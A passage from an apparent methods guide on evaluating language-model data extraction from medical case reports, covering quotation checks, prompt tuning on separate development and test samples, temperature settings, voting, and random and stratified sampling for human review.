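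A more serious limit of the quotation check is that a wrong diagnosis can pass it. Suppose the model answers "spinal tuberculosis" for the man with back pain and quotes "we started treatment for spinal tuberculosis". The answer passes because those words are in the report, but someone still has to read on to find out that the doctors changed their minds. Quotations make that review faster but do little to replace it.

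### Fifty-three questions about 24,588 abstracts

Reichenpfader, Appiagyei and colleagues (2026) used all of these checks in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction*, which covers case reports of sarcoma, a group of rare cancers of bone and soft tissue. They worked from titles and abstracts. A PubMed search returned 58,265 records, of which 42,018 had an abstract. They then used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download, to select 24,588 that described a single patient, and used the same model for every later step.

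The model also chose which facts to extract, a decision researchers normally make themselves. It read each abstract and proposed questions that the abstract could answer, such as "Where is the primary tumor located?", producing 72,909 questions in total. Much as in disease matching, embeddings were used to find similar questions and a model judged whether they asked for the same thing. Merging those that did left 1,570 fields. The researchers kept the 53 that came from at least 50 abstracts each, partly because every extra field required another 24,588 requests. Of these 53 fields, 14 took a number and 39 took labels from a fixed list.

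The model had up to three attempts at each field. It failed on 6,287 of about 1.3 million fields, or 0.5%, but these failures affected 21% of abstracts. In 61% of the failures, the model's last quotation did not appear in the abstract. In another 24%, its label was not on the list.

Two medical professionals then reviewed the model's answers for 100 randomly chosen abstracts. They compared each answer with the abstract and corrected it if it was wrong, and a third settled their disagreements. Of the 5,300 fields in the sample, 1,116 had an answer from the model, the reviewers or both. The model's answer exactly matched the reviewers' in 1,059 of these (94.9%, 95% confidence interval 93.0% to 96.4%). In 34 of the 57 mismatches, the model gave an answer where the reviewers found none. In 22 it gave a different answer from theirs, and in one it missed an answer.

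Accuracy varied a good deal between fields:

| Field | Matching answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from biopsy | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| Patient's sex | 75 of 77 | 97% |
| Primary tumour location | 45 of 47 | 96% |
| Histological type of tumour | 48 of 51 | 94% |
| Metastatic tumour location | 18 of 24 | 75% |
| Years until a second tumour | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Primary lesion location | 27 of 39 | 69% |

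The diagnosis fields did well, which is consistent with named diagnoses being among the easier things to find in a case report. The location results are harder to explain. "Primary tumour location" and "primary lesion location" cover almost the same information, and the merging step should probably have combined them. One had 79 permitted labels and the other had 231, including "Retroperitoneal space surrounding duodenum". Such a long and uneven list may have caused some of the errors. The label "Not specified" may also have caused some. It was the most common answer in the lesion field across the whole collection, and it counted as an answer even though the field already had a way to record that an abstract gave no location.

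According to the study, a genuine quotation can support a wrong answer in several ways. The quoted sentence may describe a different tumour, give the place where the cancer began when the question was about where it spread, or give a number of years counted from the wrong starting point. These errors fit the table, where the weakest fields all concern places or times.

### The blanks that nobody checked

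Reichenpfader and colleagues left the other 4,184 fields, which were blank in both the model's output and the reference, out of their main figure. Counting them as agreements would have given 5,243 matches out of 5,300, or 98.9%, but a program that left every field blank would have scored nearly 80% that way. Medical forms tend to be mostly empty. In 200 pairs of hospital notes and completed forms from an Italian hospital, Ferrazzi and colleagues found that about 90% of the items had no entry.

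Another reason not to count the blanks is that the reviewers assessed only the answers the model gave and did not search the abstracts for answers it missed. The results include one omission, but the true number is therefore unknown. If 2% of the 4,184 blanks should have had an answer, that would add 84 errors and lower agreement from 94.9% to about 88%. If 5% should have, agreement would be about 80%.

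In the full collection, the model recorded a numerical age at diagnosis for 17,770 abstracts but filled in the separate field for age category, such as "Adolescent" or "50-59", for only 5,132. At least 12,638 abstracts therefore have a numerical age but no age category, and a user who filtered the dataset by category would lose most of the patients. Failed attempts cannot account for all of these gaps, since there were only 6,287 across all 53 fields. The cause may have been the permitted categories, which were inconsistent and included "40-50 Years" and "67-71".

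To measure omissions, reviewers would have to read some abstracts and fill in the fields themselves without seeing the model's answers, which would also keep those answers from influencing theirs. They could save time by doing this for a few important fields instead of all 53.

### When the question itself is wrong

The reviewers also judged the 53 fields. They rated whether each was medically correct, relevant to a sarcoma report and clear.

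| | Reviewer 1 approved | Reviewer 2 approved | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 | 30 | 35 of 53 | 0.24 |
| Relevant | 48 | 47 | 46 of 53 | 0.29 |
| Clear | 39 | 50 | 36 of 53 | −0.10 |

Kappa was low throughout and below zero for clarity, where one reviewer found 14 fields unclear, the other found three, and no field was on both lists. Both reviewers approved only 19 of the 53 fields on all three grounds. They disagreed so much that it is hard to say how many fields are unsound, though some plainly are.

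The field for the tumour's histological subtype had two labels, squamous cell carcinoma and adenocarcinoma. Both are carcinomas, a different family of cancers from sarcomas. The model used the field for 308 abstracts, and the review sample included two of its answers, both counted as correct. The field for HIV status had "Positive", "AIDS" and "Infected" as separate labels. Counting only "Positive" would find 313 abstracts and could miss up to 184 more. In the biopsy field, where all 50 answers matched, the most common label in the full collection was "Sarcoma", which may be accurate but is of little use for telling one sarcoma from another.

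The reviewers judged each answer within the question and labels provided, so agreement on the answers cannot reveal any of this. Reichenpfader and colleagues conclude that experts should correct the fields before a large extraction begins. This would also save time, since reading 53 questions is much quicker than repeating 1.3 million requests.

### Fields written by people

In an earlier study led by Fabio Dennstädt, also published in 2026, the same group took the more usual approach of writing the questions themselves. gpt-oss-120b answered 23 yes-or-no questions about abstracts of radiotherapy case reports. Reichenpfader and colleagues give its overall F1 score as 93.64%. This measures something different from the 94.9% in the sarcoma study, because F1 depends partly on how many positive answers the model missed, and the sarcoma check did not count those. Yes-or-no questions are also easier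 to score than a choice among 231 locations.

Free text is even harder to score. In *CaseReportBench* (Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), two specialists read 138 case reports, mostly on inherited disorders of metabolism, and marked the passages that belonged in each of 14 categories, such as history, neurology and pregnancy. When they worked separately, their passages were identical in 49% of comparisons on average, and in fewer than 1% for patient history. Some differences were real disagreements, such as whether an ECG belonged under the heart or under imaging, while others were only about where a passage began or how much text it included. The specialists and one of the researchers then settled the largest differences by discussion.

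Zhang and colleagues compared the output of five models, all since replaced by newer ones, with the specialists' settled version. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, reproduced the specialists' text exactly in 38% of comparisons under its best settings, while the much larger GPT-4o did so in fewer than 5%. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's low score partly to rewording, which their measures penalise. They also counted any extracted information missing from the specialists' version as a hallucination, so a faithful paraphrase could count as one. The scores therefore reflect how closely each model copied the text and are poor evidence of how well it understood the reports.

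The scores support using a separate prompt for each category, which worked better for every model than putting all 14 categories into a single prompt. With the single prompt, no model exceeded 3.1% exact matches, and some output was not in a usable format. The sarcoma study went further and used a separate request for each field.

The two specialists rated five cases that Llama 3 8B had extracted to see whether the output was useful despite the wording. They gave the output 4 out of 5 for the accuracy of key information and called its errors fairly minor. Five cases are too few to establish an error rate, but the specialists found that the model tended to leave out negative findings. These omissions are worth checking for because a normal liver or the absence of a rash can rule out a competing diagnosis.

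## Choosing the prompt, model and temperature

An instruction that seems clear to the person who wrote it can still cause a model to make errors, and researchers usually discover this by testing the instruction on the development sample.

### Tuning on one sample and scoring on another

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a development sample and a test sample, have people label both, and put the test sample away.
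2. Decide how to pick a winner. For screening, this might be the configuration with the highest specificity among those that reach 95% sensitivity.
3. Run every configuration on the whole development sample.
4. Read the cases on which the model and the reviewers disagree, and work out why.
5. Revise the prompt and run it on the whole development sample again, since a new rule can fix one case and break three others.
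6. When revisions stop helping, freeze the configuration.
7. Run it once on the test sample and report that score.

Reading the disagreements takes the most thought, because they have different causes. These examples are invented:

| Disagreement | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers "spinal tuberculosis", the reviewer "spinal brucellosis" | The prompt has no rule for revised diagnoses | Tell the model to use the authors' latest conclusion |
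| The model finds no diagnosis in a long report | A program cut off the last page | Send the full text |
| The model labels "pulseless disease" as not rare | The right catalogue entry was not among the candidates | Supply more candidates |
| The model includes a report on two sisters, and the reviewer excludes it | The criteria never mention families | Settle the rule, then check the human labels against it |
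| The model finds a test result that the reviewer overlooked | The reviewer made a mistake | Correct the label and leave the prompt alone |

The frozen configuration includes parts that are easy to overlook, such as the examples in the prompt and the program that reads the model's replies. McKinney and colleagues also suggest sending each case in a fresh request, so that earlier cases cannot influence later ones.

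In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure with clinic notes on interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions and tuned them with GPT-4o on the notes of 10 patients. The first versions were a sentence or two long and did badly. The researchers had ChatGPT expand them into sets of rules, and a physician then adjusted the rules wherever the model had gone wrong. Under these rules, for example, an emergency room visit did not count as a hospitalisation, and the model had to follow the assessment and plan if two parts of a note conflicted about the diagnosis.

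After three to five rounds of prompt revision, GPT-4o answered every question correctly for all 10 patients. On 100 new patients, 95.5% of its answers were correct. The perfect score is almost useless as an estimate of accuracy, because the physician kept revising the prompt until the model got every answer right. The 95.5% is a fair estimate for that clinic, although the researchers could not fully fix the model version because they used a hospital gateway that did not report which version had answered.

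A sample's name may not show whether researchers used it for tuning. A "held-out subset" may be cases set aside for tuning or cases never used for it, and only the latter give an unbiased score. "Validation" is also ambiguous. Chen, Maddali and colleagues call their 100 test patients the validation cohort, whereas in machine learning a validation set is usually the one used for tuning. It is safer to check what the researchers did after they saw the first score than to rely on the name. If they changed the prompt, those cases became part of the development sample, and they needed new cases for the test.

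### Why the best prompt looks better than it is

Suppose researchers write 20 prompts, each of which is truly 90% accurate, and try them all on 100 cases. By luck, some prompts will score 87% and others 93%. The typical size of this luck, called the standard error, is:

```
√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points
```

If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of the 20 would be about 95.6% on average, or 1.87 standard errors above 90%. The bell curve fits imperfectly this close to 100%, and an exact calculation gives 95.2%. Either way, the researchers would see an improvement of more than five points that isn't real.

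The real effect is smaller, because the prompts are tested on the same cases. A confusing report causes errors with most prompts and an easy one with very few, so the prompts' scores tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two prompts' errors were 0.5, the winning score would average about 94%. A larger sample also shrinks the effect. With 1,000 cases, the number RareLens used for tuning, the winning score would average just under 92% even if the prompts' scores were independent.

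It still makes sense to choose the prompt with the highest score, because prompts differ in quality and the highest scorer is probably one of the better ones. But it is a mistake to publish that score as the prompt's accuracy.

Automated prompt optimisation makes the problem worse because it can try hundreds of prompts on the development sample. A language model proposes new wordings, often after reading a list of the current prompt's mistakes. A program scores each wording, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. If 500 independent prompts were all truly 90% accurate, the best score on 100 cases would average nearly 98%. Researchers can reduce this overestimate by splitting the development sample, running the optimisation on one part and choosing among the finalists on the other. They still need an untouched test sample at the end.

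### Six prompts for patient profiles

Researchers who study insurance claims or hospital records often identify patients by a diagnosis code, but some patients with the code do not have the disease. Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication*, tested whether a model could tell which patients have the disease. A system called KEEPER pulled the relevant entries from each patient's record, such as symptoms, earlier illnesses, tests and treatments, and arranged them in a short profile for the model to judge. The profiles consist of coded entries, so the task differs from reading a case report, but the tuning problem is the same.

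The development sample had 358 patients and covered six diseases. The researchers deliberately picked difficult patients, and a single reviewer labelled them. They started with a bare question for GPT-4 and added to it:

| Prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| + discuss the evidence for and against | 98.0% | 7.3% |
| + write a clinical narrative | 97.5% | 19.4% |
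| + a diagnosis alone is not enough | 81.9% | 83.1% |
| + how to handle uncertainty | 86.8% | 83.9% |
| + two worked examples | 82.8% | 73.4% |

With the first prompt, GPT-4 accepted nearly everyone. Asking it to discuss the evidence and write a narrative, both standard ways of getting a model to reason before it answers, helped only a little. The researchers noticed that the model was giving too much weight to recorded diagnoses and warned it against this. The warning raised specificity by 64 points but lowered sensitivity by 16. The worked examples lowered both figures, so the researchers dropped them. They chose the fifth prompt because it had the highest average of sensitivity and specificity.

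They then gave the same prompt to three other models. Llama-2 had a specificity of only 12.9%. Sheep-Duck-Llama-2, a modified version of it, reached 62.1%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 58.9%. These figures probably understate how well the other models can perform, since the researchers had written the prompt to address GPT-4's mistakes.

The final prompt went to GPT-4 and Sheep-Duck-Llama-2 on three test sets:

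| | Test set 1 | Test set 2 | Test set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Four new ones | The same four | The six from development |
| Source | Hospital records | Insurance claims | Insurance claims |
| Patients | 80, half of them likely cases | 80, half of them likely cases | 150, chosen at random |
| Reference standard | Two reviewers with full charts, who settled every disagreement | Majority vote of five reviewers with profiles | Majority vote of five reviewers with profiles |
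| Sensitivity | Both models similar to human reviewers | Both models higher than human reviewers | GPT-4 at the low end of the human range, the other model higher |
| Specificity | Both models similar to human reviewers | Both models at the low end of the human range | GPT-4 nearly perfect, the other model much lower |

Across the ten diseases, sensitivity ranged from 78% to 98% and specificity from 48% to 98%. The results from the first two test sets are encouraging because the prompt worked on diseases that were not used to design it. But with the same instructions, GPT-4 leaned towards accepting patients in the second set and rejecting them in the third. A prompt that balances sensitivity and specificity well in one collection may therefore need checking again in another.

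GPT-4's specificity was also higher in the third test set than in development, whereas the selection effect would have made it lower. The most likely reason is that the development patients were chosen for being difficult. Difficult cases help reveal faults in a prompt, but scores on them are a poor guide to performance on ordinary cases.

The reviewers for the second and third sets saw the same profiles as the models, so their votes could not reveal errors caused by information missing from a profile. This may matter most for viral hepatitis A, where both people and models did worse. The researchers think the cause was missing laboratory results. With only 20 or 25 patients per disease, the results for any one disease are rough.

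All this took 1,828 human reviews. Schuemie and colleagues note that automated prompt optimisation might have found a better prompt, but would have required more labelled cases than was feasible. With the finished prompt, GPT-4 judged 25,000 possible cases of rheumatoid arthritis for about $900, compared with an estimated $2.5 million for human review. KEEPER remains in use. According to a presentation by OHDSI (2026), the research network that maintains it, the model now records its confidence along with its decision, and researchers can connect KEEPER to models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, or to one running on their own computers.

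### Prompt wording in other studies

Specific rules seem to help more than general prompting techniques. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared 15 models and six prompting strategies on medical reports from several hospitals, in several languages. Strategies such as adding worked examples often beat a plain request, but the gains were small, and results varied more between extraction tasks than between models. The researchers still recommend defining the prompt carefully, which they found often helps more than trying several large models. This is consistent with the small gains from prompting strategies if "defining" means spelling out what counts as an answer, as the lung physician did.

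*Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Data Standardization*, also from 2025, found larger differences between prompts. The task was to convert clinical data into FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. GPT-4o's accuracy was about 62% with its weakest prompt and about 70% with its best. A Llama model's accuracy ranged from about 32% to 48%, and a different prompt worked best for it. For each model, the top two prompts had similar accuracy, so the study is only weak evidence that each model needs its own prompt, but it is a good reason to test prompts and models in combination.

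Trivial changes in wording can matter too. *Benchmarking large language models for identifying transcription factor regulatory interactions*, a study of how genes are controlled, found that removing the word "Please" from the prompt made a small Llama model more accurate. That effect would be hard to predict, and it would be unwise to expect it from another model.

### What temperature does

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It gives every candidate for the next position a score, and the temperature, T, determines how the scores become probabilities:

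```
                              exp(score / T)
probability of a candidate = --------------------------------------
                              sum of exp(score / T) over all candidates
```

The man in the invented report had spinal brucellosis, but his doctors first treated him for tuberculosis. After writing "spinal", the model might have two candidates for the next word, "tuberculosis" with a score of 2 and "brucellosis" with a score of 1.

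| Temperature | "tuberculosis" (wrong) | "brucellosis" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The formula cannot divide by zero, so at temperature 0 the software takes the candidate with the highest score. The answer is then the same every time and, in this case, always wrong. If "brucellosis" had the higher score, lowering the temperature would help as much as it hurts here. Temperature controls how consistently the model gives the highest-scoring answer but does not affect whether that answer is correct.

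In the gene-regulation study, an early Gemini model scored 32.3% on one type of question at its default temperature, plus or minus 7 points between runs. At temperature 0, it scored 26.7% every time.

Even at temperature 0, a model on a company's servers may give different answers to the same prompt. *Temperature & Sampling Parameters*, a short guide on a personal website, attributes this to floating-point arithmetic and batching. Computers round the numbers they calculate with, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change that order. The difference is usually harmless, but if two candidates for the next word have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then differ.

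Some services also let users fix a seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. But OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, warns that some models may still give different answers with the same seed.

### Models that no longer accept the setting

Many of the newest models reason at length before they answer, and their makers have restricted or removed the temperature setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting, and some values make the request fail. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it unless they have turned reasoning off, which two of the models do not allow. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0. Two newer Google models ignore the setting, according to a post on Vincent Schmalbach's website about Google's migration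 guide.

| Model | Temperature, as of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Leave out |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Leave out |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Leave out unless reasoning is off |
| Gemini 3 models | Keep at 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No effect |

A setting that has no effect is easier to overlook than one that causes an error. Researchers could send "temperature 0" with 100,000 requests, get an answer to each, and report the setting in good faith without knowing that it did nothing. Studies that compare several models may also be unable to run them all under the same conditions. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in several languages, used a temperature of 0.7 for the models that accepted the setting and left it out for the rest.

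Reasoning models usually have an effort setting instead of a temperature setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Researchers should set the effort level explicitly, because defaults differ between models. According to Anthropic, a request without an effort level runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and at high on Claude Fable 5.2, so switching between them would change the effort level as well as the model.

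### Experiments on temperature

For extraction, temperature seems to make little difference to accuracy. Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, ran a Qwen model on 2,073 Hungarian pathology reports and compared its answers with a database experts compiled by hand. The table shows four of the seven facts they extracted.

| Temperature | Organ | Tumour type | Tumour stage | Tumour size |
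|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.8% | 87.6% | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 88.3% | 95.5% | 79.5% |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 88.1% | 95.5% | 78.3% |
| 1.0 | 95.7% | 88.3% | 95.6% | 78.9% |
| 2.0 | 95.2% | 87.9% | 95.2% | 77.4% |

At a temperature of 0.2, accuracy was highest for tumour size but lowest for lymph node stage. Choosing 0.2 because of the tumour size result would risk mistaking luck for an improvement, as with the 20 prompts. Posta and colleagues suggest that the text and the fixed answer format largely determined the answers, with little random variation. They repeated the extraction only at 0.1, where the results barely changed. The steady accuracy at 2.0 does not show that individual answers were equally steady, since a model can make the same number of errors on different reports.

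In the FHIR study, GPT-4o's score varied much less with temperature than with the prompt. It scored 68.2% at a temperature of 0, 68.8% at 0.5 and 67.8% at 1. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025) found no significant difference between zero and default temperature for three models, but it used only 36 clinical cases and could easily have missed a small difference.

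*Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs* (2026) suggests a slight advantage for low temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 lowered the score in 52 of 84 configurations and raised it in 23. The median change was a drop of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, although one small Mistral model typically lost 0.12. The researchers ran each configuration only once per temperature, so some of these changes are probably chance.

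If a model allows the temperature to be set, 0 or a value close to it is a reasonable choice for extraction. A low temperature reduces accuracy little, if at all, and makes errors easier to trace. When an answer changes after the prompt is revised, the revision is the most likely reason. The exact value hardly matters if it is low. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, eight model configurations gave the same diagnosis at 0 and at 0.1 in 97.5% of 1,536 comparisons. The check excluded two Claude configurations because Anthropic had already retired those versions.

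### Repeated runs and voting

Researchers can also run the same case several times and keep the most common answer. This works well when the model gets the case right on most runs. If each run is right 73% of the time and the runs are independent, the majority of five runs will be right about 87% of the time.

Voting lowers accuracy on cases the model usually gets wrong. At a temperature of 1, the model in the brucellosis example is right 27% of the time, and a vote of five runs would reduce that to 12%. Like a lower temperature, voting favours the answer the model already gives most often. It cannot restore a page that a program cut off or settle what an unclear criterion means. If a model misses some diagnoses about as often as it overcalls others, the gains and losses from voting may largely cancel out. That could be why *Consistency–accuracy correlation in hard-prompted LLMs for entity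 and relation extraction*, which tested models on texts about plant health, found that repeated runs made the results slightly more consistent but hardly more accurate.

Chen, Maddali and colleagues ran each of their 12 models ten times on every question. The models at temperature 0 gave almost the same answers each time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was only 70.2% accurate. The reasoning models, which ran at a fixed temperature of 1, were less repeatable but about 97% accurate. Their answers matched their own majority answer between 93% and 100% of the time.

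Repeated runs are perhaps more useful for finding doubtful cases than for settling them. If a model answers "rare" three times and "not rare" twice, a person should probably read the report. Researchers who use repeated runs this way need to include them in the frozen configuration and score the whole procedure on the test sample. They should not treat a label as verified because every run agreed, since GPT-3.5 Turbo also repeated its wrong answers in nearly every run.

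## Drawing the sample and running the human review

A score on the test sample holds for the whole collection only if the sample resembles the collection. The first 200 reports in a file may all come from one journal, and a sample picked by hand will reflect someone's idea of a typical report.

### Simple random sampling

The simplest way to draw the sample is to give every report the same chance of selection. Researchers number the reports, have a program pick 200 at random, and record the seed so that others can repeat the draw. They should draw from all the reports the model screened, including those it rejected.

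*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes what the reviewed cases prove from what random sampling lets researchers infer. Suppose people review 100 of 10,000 labels and find 95 correct. That proves only that between 95 and 9,995 of the labels are correct, because the other 9,900 could all be wrong or all be right. Random sampling makes both extremes very unlikely, so researchers can justify a much narrower range.

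Even a perfect score leaves room for error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 100 random reports is (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295
```

A team that finds no errors in a sample of 100 reports can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. A collection of 100,000 reports could still contain about 3,000 errors. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of reports checked closely approximates this limit, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

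Sensitivity is harder to measure because only the eligible reports count towards it. If 10% of reports are eligible, a random sample of 200 will hold about 20 of them. If the model finds 18, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. That range comes from Wilson's formula, a standard method that copes well with small samples:

```
            p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )
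interval = ------------------------------------------
                         1 + z²/n
```

Here p is the measured share (0.9), n is the number of eligible reports (20, not 200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table shows the results of both calculations for other sample sizes.

| Random reports reviewed | Eligible reports, if 10% are eligible | 95% interval if the model finds 90% of them | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers find no errors |
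|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 60% to 98% | 3% |
| 200 | 20 | 70% to 97% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 50 | 79% to 96% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 83% to 94% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 85% to 93% | 0.15% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many reports. The size of the collection hardly matters, and 200 random reports from 10,000 are about as informative as 200 from a million. Low prevalence greatly increases the number of reports a team has to review. If only 2% were eligible, the team would have to review about 500 to find ten eligible ones, and would still have the wide interval in the first row.

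### Sampling included and excluded reports separately

When eligible reports are scarce, researchers often draw one sample from the reports the model included and another from those it excluded. In this form of stratified sampling, each group is a stratum. Researchers can draw these samples only after the frozen configuration has run on the collection, and they should leave out any reports they used for tuning.

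However, the combined sample no longer resembles the collection. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical program that searches 1,100 patient records for a disease. The program flags 100 patients, and reviewers check 50 of those and 50 of the rest.

| | Reviewed | Have the disease | Patients in the group | Estimated number with the disease |
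|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 49 | 100 | 98 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 3 | 1,000 | 60 |

Among the reviewed patients alone, the program found 49 of 52, a sensitivity of 94%. But each reviewed patient represents two patients in the flagged group or 20 in the unflagged group. With those weights, the program found 98 of 158, a sensitivity of 62%. The weighting doesn't change precision, which is calculated only from the flagged group.

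Bhasin and colleagues give an interval of 55% to 68% for the corrected sensitivity, which looks much too narrow because the estimate of 60 missed patients rests on three people. The study's interval for the unflagged group implies that the program could have missed from 21 to 162 patients, which would put sensitivity between about 38% and 82%. Reviewing 400 unflagged patients and finding the same 6% with the disease would narrow that range to between 53% and 71%. Reviewers should therefore usually spend most of their time on the larger, unflagged group.

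The same correction works for any number of strata:

```
overall accuracy = sum over strata of
                   (stratum size / collection size) × (share correct in its sample)
```

Researchers could divide reports into strata by journal, language, assigned label or the model's stated confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that the confidence figures need not be accurate for the strata to be useful. Answers marked "99% sure" might be right only 80% of the time, and the strata would still help as long as less confident answers were wrong more often.

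Well-chosen strata can reduce the spread of the estimates for the same amount of reviewing. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared random sampling with a design that took 60 text passages from each of ten strata, repeating each method 1,000 times. Both methods estimated sensitivity correctly on average, but stratifying cut the reported spread of the estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. The spread for precision fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

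Stratifying doesn't guarantee enough positive cases, though. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a program that looks for rule violations in records of AI agents taking tests. The researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records per test, but they struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their sensitivity intervals were wide.

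If a label is very rare, reviewers can read every case the model gave it to. This gives the label's exact precision, apart from reviewers' mistakes, but they still need to read a sample of the other cases to estimate how many the model missed.

### Several judgements on one case

Thirty assessments provide less evidence than their number suggests if they cover only ten cases. *MedCaseAgent*, which is mainly about an AI system that writes case reports from clinical notes, also tested whether language models could stand in for clinicians in scoring the reports. For example, five clinicians each assessed six of ten hospital cases, giving three assessments per case. The researchers then paired each of the 30 assessments with a model's assessment of the same text.

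One question was whether the text contained any invented content. The clinicians and the model answered no in all 30 pairs. These pairs cover only ten cases, with three clinicians reading each text. If a text contains no inventions, all three will probably say so, so the second and third opinions add little. With ten as the sample size, an error rate above 26% would be unlikely. If the 30 pairs were independent, that limit would be about 10%.

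A common approximation covers the range between those two extremes:

```
effective sample size = judgements / (1 + (m − 1) × r)
```

Here m is the number of judgements per case and r is the correlation between judgements on the same case. With three judgements per case and a correlation of 0.5, the 30 assessments carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. *MedCaseAgent* acknowledges that its agreement statistics do not account for repeated cases or clinicians. In addition, no text in the check contained invented information, so the perfect agreement is no evidence that the model would catch it.

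The same problem arises when a model labels one report many times or fills in many fields from it. *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) ran a model 30 times on each of 893 pathology reports. For report-level decisions, it took the majority answer for each report and calculated intervals from the number of reports. Treating all 26,790 answers as independent would have made those intervals about five times too narrow.

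The *MedCaseAgent* project reviewed its test collection much more thoroughly. Twenty-three researchers and experts with medical or biomedical backgrounds shared the review of all 632 candidate cases. They removed 30 with faulty facts, then checked the rarity labels of the other 602 and removed 18 more, leaving 584. Before adjudication, they agreed on the facts in 94% of cases and on the rarity labels in 87%. They therefore disagreed about roughly 78 labels but removed only 18 cases, so adjudication must have upheld most of the disputed labels.

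Reviewing every case avoids sampling error, though reviewers can still make mistakes. The results apply only to the cases reviewed. The 584 cases all date from 2026 and belong to a collection of 154,872 going back to 2000. Older reports may be harder or easier to label, so the error rate in the 2026 cases is only a rough estimate of the rate in the rest.

### Setting up the review

The expertise reviewers need depends on the question. Almost any careful reader can tell whether a report concerns a single patient, but deciding whether two names mean the same rare disease may take a specialist. Reviewers should practise on cases from the development sample and discuss their mistakes before they start on the test sample. If the written rules change during practice, the model's prompt probably needs the same change.

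For the test itself, each reviewer works alone on a form such as this invented one:

```
Report 0417
Does the report state a final diagnosis?    yes / no / uncertain
If yes, copy the diagnosis:
Copy the sentence that supports your answer:
```

The form leaves out the model's answer, and reviewers should receive the reports in random order. If they receive a batch of excluded reports and then a batch of included ones, they can guess what the model decided. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for studies of medical language models, recommends testing whether such precautions worked, for example by asking reviewers whether they could tell which answers came from a model.

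Once both reviewers have finished, adjudication settles their disagreements. The reviewers should save a record of their original answers, because the adjudicated answers alone aren't enough to calculate the kappa between reviewers.

Human answers can still be wrong. In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, people extracting facts from eye-surgery records were right only 82% of the time. When an AI tool and the first human review disagreed about complications after surgery, the tool was right 78% of the time. Disagreements between the model and the reviewers are worth rechecking, but rechecking them alone can only raise the model's score, because every correction turns a disagreement into an agreement. Someone should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which cases are agreements and which are disagreements.

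A blinded random sample can also expose a pattern of errors. It rarely finds every error of that kind, but a targeted search can then look for the rest. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a reviewer checked a model's labels on 300 texts, 50 for each of six diagnoses. The results led the researchers to doubt the positive labels that the model had based on symptoms alone. They reviewed all 186 such labels in their patient cohort and changed 118 to negative.

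### When reviewers see the model's answer

Showing reviewers the model's answer may save them time and improve their work. Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, using the hospital notes of 160 cancer patients receiving immunotherapy, which can cause skin reactions. Two pairs of trained reviewers, none of them dermatologists, decided whether each patient had had such a reaction. One pair had only the notes, while the other also saw GPT-4o's answer and the passages supporting it. A dermatologist who specialises in cancer patients provided the reference standard.

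| | Notes only | With the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79% | 91% |
| Specificity | 87% | 92% |
| Precision | 76% | 86% |
| Agreement between the two reviewers | 76.5% | 92.6% |

The assisted pair also did better than GPT-4o alone, which had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 88% in a test on 100 patients. The time saved is less clear. According to the abstract, review time fell by about half, but a figure legend gives 15 minutes without the model and 10 with it, and both numbers are the reviewers' own estimates.

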